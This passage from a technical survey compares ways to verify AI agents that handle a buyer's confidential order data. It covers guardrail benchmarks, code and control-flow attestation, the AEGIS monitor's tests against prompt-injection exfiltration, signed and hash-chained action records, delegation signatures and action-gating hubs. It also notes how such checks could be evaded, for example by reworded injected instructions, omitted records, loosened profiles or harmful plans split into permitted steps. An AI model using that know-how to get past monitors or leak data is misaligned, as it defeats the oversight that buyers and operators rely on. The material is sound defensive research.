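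A guardrail can get different scores on the same benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a rival guardrail, reports an F1 of 0.30 for Llama Guard 3-8B on ToxicChat's unsafe items, while Jin and colleagues got 0.56 for the same model and dataset. The set-ups presumably differed, so a community that approves guardrails would first have to specify such details. It should also test guardrails in software that developers already use. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) does so with agents built on two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, because most earlier benchmarks relied on simulated or custom-built environments.

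Approval also creates a shared target, because if thousands of agents run the same guardrail, a dishonest developer who learns to get past it can do so wherever it runs. Public benchmarks also let guardrail makers tune their products to the test cases. The approving body could keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly. It should also approve a guardrail for a stated purpose and a limited time, with published rates of missed leaks and false alarms, so that a buyer can judge whether those rates are acceptable for its own data.

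For the order data, the best candidate may be a short program, rather than a language model, that allows outgoing messages only to addresses the buyer has signed. A reviewer could read all of it, and a developer would have much less to tune against than with a model that judges wording. The program still wouldn't prevent the seller's agent from using the buyer's target prices against the buyer when the two negotiate.

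## Checking what the agent does after launch

An address filter limits where the seller's agent can send messages, but the buyer also wants evidence of what the agent did with the order. Researchers were looking for ways to attest a program's behavior long before language models existed, because even then a program's hash was a poor indicator of how it behaved.

### Earlier ways to attest conduct

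*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed running a program in a trusted virtual machine, a modified version of Java's, that could observe the program and report its properties to a remote party. In a file-sharing test, the remote party sent this virtual machine a "protocol watcher", which checked that the program announced its own network address and offered only files it had. The checks caused no measurable delay. The same watcher worked with different versions of the program, so a patch did not require a new reference value.

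*PRIMA* (Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar, 2006) measures a program's code and also where its inputs could come from. It uses the operating system's access rules to draw a graph, with an arrow from process A to process B if B can read something that A can modify. A verifier accepts a trusted process only if every arrow into it comes from another trusted process or leads to an interface that filters untrusted data.

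Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its own code. Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divided a program into blocks and updated a hash each time execution left one:

*Hᵢ* = Hash(*Hᵢ*₋₁, *Nᵢ*)

*Nᵢ* identifies the block. The device signs the final hash with the verifier's nonce, and the verifier checks whether that hash is in a list it calculated from the legitimate paths. If an attacker diverts the program onto another path, the hash changes. *HPCCFA* (2026), a variant of this method, distinguishes it from control-flow integrity, which tries to prevent the diversion instead of producing evidence of it.

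These methods fit language models poorly. Abera and colleagues tested theirs on a syringe pump with a program of 13,000 instructions, and nobody knows an efficient way to list every path through a large general-purpose program. Such a list would help little anyway, because a model does almost the same calculations whether it reveals a target price or refuses to, and only the data differ. Abera and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data, such as redirecting a pointer so that a program sends out a private key by its usual route. *LO-FAT* (2017), a hardware version of the method, has the same limit.

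Few useful agents would pass information-flow measurement under the rules that Jaeger and colleagues used. An agent that reads a supplier's brochure has taken in untrusted data, and no known filter reliably removes hidden instructions from ordinary language.

The older methods are better suited to the gateway, which is ordinary software. For example, control-flow attestation could give evidence that each outgoing message went through the code that calls the guardrail.

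### Monitoring the agent's effects on its machine

AEGIS, the system that *Attestation is All You Need* describes, ignores the model's reasoning and checks what the agent does to files, network connections and other programs. Its designers call this behavioural attestation. They built it for research clusters, where many users share storage and machines and an injected instruction could turn an authorised agent against its own user. It works in four stages:

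1. *Constraints.* Each agent gets a signed profile of what its task requires: the files it may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, how much data it may send and which other agents it may share data with. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job number so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.
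2. *Monitoring.* A program on each machine observes the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to an address, for example. Every second, it signs a report with a log of these accesses, counts of the data moved and a hash of the agent's process state.
3. *Verdict.* A central verifier compares the report with the profile and rates it on a five-step scale from "compliant" to "critical violation". It also compares agents with one another. If one writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert about a possible hidden channel.
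4. *Containment.* Depending on the verdict, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared storage, suspends its job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

The researchers tested AEGIS on a real machine against four attacks, with three trials of each. It detected every one.

| Attack | How it worked | Data sent out before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | A data file on shared storage contained hidden instructions | 68 bytes |
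| Shared machine | Another user's job left instructions in a temporary folder | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returned instructions along with its output | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | One agent left data in a shared folder and another sent it out | 503 bytes |

Detection took about half a second, because each attack began midway through a one-second reporting interval. With reports every 100 milliseconds, the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, but the verifier's share of processor time rose from 0.04% to 0.44%. In tests that only opened or read files, monitoring made opening a file 24% slower and reading one 28% slower.

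AEGIS acts after a leak has begun. A response within half a second is fast enough to save most of a genomics dataset, but a target price fits easily into 50 bytes, so it could get out before AEGIS stops the leak. AEGIS would therefore protect the buyer's later orders better than the current one.

On recorded traces of the same four attacks, network leak prevention, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two. Software that analysed each agent in isolation detected none.

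The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because each attack in the controlled test was caught by only one mechanism, and the same team designed both the attacks and the mechanisms. AEGIS caught all four attacks with every mechanism on, but only three (75%) when the researchers switched off any one of these: the volume limits, the detection of sensitive files, the comparison between agents, or an optional layer that searches tool outputs and messages for known patterns of injected instructions. Without that layer, which is off by default, AEGIS missed the compromised tool. A profile that restricted only file paths caught nothing. An attacker who rewords an instruction so that it matches no known pattern might well get through.

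AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows. This sample is small, so even a system that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate actions would have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them. False alarms matter because AEGIS can end a job automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating observed behaviour as candidate evidence, to be weighed by severity, persistence and source before anyone changes the agent's permissions. This would keep some honest agents from being wrongly stopped or restricted, but if the first suspicious email already disclosed a buyer's prices, waiting for a second would not protect that buyer.

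A profile that permits too much has the same weakness as a badly written policy, because a leak to a permitted address violates nothing.

A more basic problem for the buyer is that AEGIS serves the cluster's operator, who runs the verifier. The design also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler are trustworthy. A seller that ran AEGIS on its own servers could loosen the profile or make the monitor omit a connection from its reports. To rely on AEGIS, the buyer would need the agent, the operating system and the monitor to run inside a measured TEE. The reports would have to go to a verifier the buyer chose, with a profile the buyer had approved. The seller might object, because the reports list every file its agent opens.

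### Signed records of actions

A less intrusive option is for the seller's system to keep a signed record of each action, which the buyer can examine if something goes wrong. The hash of tool calls in a TRACE record is a simple example. In his IETF draft, Sokolov describes a fuller version, the action evidence package. For each action, it contains:

- an identifier, so that nobody can present the same action twice
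- a hash of the permission under which the agent acted
- a hash of the request, taken at the point where it could have an effect
- a hash of the outcome
- a hash of the platform evidence for the machine
- optionally, a hash of the previous record.

In Sokolov's example, a person authorises an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. A buyer could likewise permit the seller's agent to give a delivery address to one named carrier until Friday. An auditor could later check whether the carrier and the date fell within that permission.

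On its own, such a record is the seller's statement about itself, so Sokolov ties it to the platform evidence in both directions. On a machine with a TPM, this could work as follows:

1. The recording program computes *o*, the hash of the outcome.
2. It passes *o* to the TPM, which replaces the value *v* in one of its registers with *v*′ = Hash(*v* ‖ *o*).
3. The TPM signs its register values together with the verifier's nonce.
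4. The recording program puts a hash of this signed evidence into the record and signs the record.

The verifier starts from the approved value of *v*, recomputes *v*′ and compares it with the signed one. If the seller substitutes another outcome, the values differ. With only the link in step 4, the seller could attach the same genuine evidence to any outcome. Sokolov produced this mismatch in his verifier test, described earlier, by substituting an outcome, but he had to give the verifier the expected *v*′ in advance. A real deployment can't do that, because every new record produces a new value.

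The binding doesn't guarantee that the recorded outcome is true. If the carrier's system returns an error and the recording program writes "delivered", every check still passes. The buyer can read the measured code to see how the program obtains the outcome, but a receipt signed by the carrier would be stronger evidence.

A competitor could work out a hashed price by trying every likely value, as with the hash of a short policy. Adding a secret random number to the price before hashing prevents this.

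*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording a whole session. It has entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, the model's reasoning and system events, and it names the recording program separately from the agent. This separation matters because, as they warn, an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so if the recorder signs once an hour, the seller has up to an hour to edit the record undetected.

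Complete records have drawbacks for the buyer too. Some model providers encrypt their models' reasoning, which leaves an auditor dependent on the provider. The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, so a record that includes the order preserves the target prices for that long, even if the agent's memory is wiped when the order is complete. The seller could instead keep a salted hash of the order in the record and delete the text.

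### What a hash chain reveals

If each record contains the hash of the one before, the records form a chain. Suppose the seller's agent sends five messages about an order, the last to a competitor. The table shows what the seller could do to the records and whether the chain would expose it.

| What the seller does | Does the chain reveal it? | What else would |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, removes or reorders a record in the middle | Yes, because the next record no longer matches | |
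| Makes the change and signs all the later records again | No | An earlier copy of the latest hash, held by the buyer or a public log |
| Drops the fifth record | No, because the first four still form a valid chain | The same copy, if it includes the fifth record |
| Never records the fifth message | No | A recorder that is the only program able to send messages |
| Shows different chains to different buyers | No | Buyers or independent parties comparing hashes |
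| Records a false outcome | No | A signed receipt from the recipient |

Omission is the hardest problem to solve with cryptography, because an unrecorded action leaves nothing to hash. *Proof of Execution* (2026) explicitly assumes that the record is complete and gives this assumption its own term when calculating the probability of a false proof. A system can satisfy the assumption by giving the necessary credentials only to the program that carries out actions. In the seller's case, the measured gateway would hold the email account's password and record each message before sending it. The model could still generate a request to email the competitor, but it could not send the email without a record.

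### Tracing a leak through several companies

The seller's agent may pass part of the work to a carrier's agent. If the order turns up at a competitor, the buyer needs to know which company released the document and whether the seller had delegated the work. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes evidence for both. Each company's hosting software, which holds the key that the agent never sees, signs a hash of every output it releases. Every output also has a record of the delegation that led to it.

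In a simple design, the carrier's record contains a hash of the seller's record, and only the carrier signs it. A thief with the carrier's key can then forge a record that names any company as the one that delegated the work, so an innocent seller could get the blame. Liu and Yu therefore have both companies sign the same statement, *τ*:

*τ* = (label, Hash(seller's record), carrier's record)

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. The thief can't produce the seller's signature, so the verifier rejects the forgery. Each record also includes its depth in the delegation chain. If a record at the third step arrives with only one ancestor, the verifier knows that one is missing.

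Liu and Yu tested their designs with 27,000 altered sets of records, and the verifiers rejected all of them. They interpret this as a test of the software rather than the cryptography. In a live workflow on one laptop, with two agents, a tool server and a small language model, all 30 tasks produced valid records. The average task took 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without the evidence.

The double signature requires the seller's signing service to be online whenever its agent delegates across companies, and the delegation fails if the service doesn't respond. The scheme doesn't help if someone has stolen both keys or the two companies collude. It also assumes that each company's hosting software correctly signs what it releases. If the seller is dishonest, the buyer has no reason to believe this unless the seller's software runs in a measured TEE. Even then, the signature shows which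 bytes were released, but not whether the agent should have released them.

### Checking the action instead of the agent

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, takes a different view, in which nobody needs to verify the agent at all. Society doesn't monitor a doctor's thoughts before allowing a prescription for a controlled drug. It requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for drug interactions, each from an independent source. He proposes the same arrangement for agents:

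1. The agent tells a hub which action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the facts it needs confirmed.
2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent source, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls an oracle. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another request.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, then applies a fixed policy. It refuses if anything is missing.
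4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrowly limited token. It records the decision in a log.

In one of his examples, an agent wants to release new software. The hub allows this only if the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved it, all comments have been resolved, and a scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent only carries the statements. Even if it is running an unknown model or has been hijacked, it can't forge the test service's signature.

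Other systems also check actions before they take effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists several, including Progent, which enforces rules about an agent's tools, and ToolGate, which checks conditions before and after a tool call. Salfeld-Nebgen objects to relying on such runtime controls because a tool call can look normal even when its correctness depends on a fact missing from the call, such as whether a licence is still valid.

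His approach has limits, most of which he acknowledges. An oracle may be wrong or compromised. A fact may change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time narrows the gap. Somebody has to decide which actions need approval. An agent can also divide a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy.

For the buyer, the approach works much better for some actions than for others. When the seller's agent requests payment, for example, the buyer's bank can act as the hub and pay only after an independent warehouse has signed for the goods. The buyer then doesn't need to know what software the seller runs, because the seller can't get the money any other way.

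Disclosure is different, because once the seller's agent has read the target price, it can reveal it by any route the hub doesn't control, including the wording of an ordinary quotation to someone else. The hub can prevent this only if every message must pass through it and it can recognise the price in any of them. If the seller runs the hub, the buyer also needs evidence that the hub is running the program the seller claims, which is again a remote attestation problem.

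### Choosing for the order data

Suppose the seller's agent tries to email the buyer's target prices to a competitor. The approaches would help at different moments.

| Approach | What happens | What the buyer relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow attestation of the gateway | The buyer can confirm that the email went through the guardrail, but not that the guardrail judged it correctly | A gateway simple enough for someone to list its valid paths |
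| Monitoring such as AEGIS | The verifier notices an unapproved connection, probably after the prices have gone | A strict profile, and a monitor and verifier outside the seller's control |
| Signed action records | An investigator can later find the email and the permission the agent claimed for it | A recorder that no message can bypass |
| Delegation records | An investigator can identify the company that released the prices | Honest hosting software at each company |
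| Attested preconditions | The hub blocks the email unless the buyer has signed its consent to that recipient | A hub that controls every way out |

Only the last approach is designed to stop the email before it leaves, so the buyer should put that check first. The measured gateway can act as the hub by applying the earlier filter of buyer-signed addresses, and should also record the attempts it blocks. The buyer's agent would receive the latest hash after each message, so the seller could not later shorten the chain unnoticed. Monitoring is a useful addition when the agent has to work with many files and programs the gateway can't control.
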